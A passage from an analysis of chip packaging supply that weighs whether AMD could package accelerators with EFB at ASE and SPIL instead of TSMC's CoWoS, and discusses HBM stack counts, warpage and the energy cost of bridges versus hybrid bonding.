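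The comparison also changes if ASE and SPIL can convert their lines. EFB and CoWoS-L are very similar, so they probably need much of the same equipment. A line that AMD helps to pay for in 2026 could later package accelerators. On the July call, analyst Haas Liu asked whether ASE was concentrating on capacity it could convert between uses. The answer was about construction and did not settle the question.

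### Could AMD use EFB in accelerators again?

Su said in May that AMD would divide its products between CoWoS and EFB. The EFB products could include an accelerator, but she did not say that AMD planned one. Tung commented on new packages at ASE without naming the packages or the customers.

An EFB accelerator would help supply more directly than Venice does, because SPIL or ASE could attach the HBM without using a CoWoS line. The MI200 was already made this way, with eight HBM stacks. A module with 12 stacks would cover several thousand square millimetres, more than the 3,000 that SPIL's engineers tested in 2024, and there would be more warpage to control. At the forum where he described SPIL's work, Chiang said that stiffening structures added during packaging had reduced warpage and improved yield, and that customers would see them soon.

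For a processor with stacked dies like the MI455X's, TSMC would still have to hybrid-bond the dies and then ship the stacks to Taichung or Kaohsiung. AMD could avoid that step by designing an accelerator without stacked dies, but cache traffic would then have to move sideways through the bridges, which takes several times as much energy per bit as moving it through hybrid bonds.
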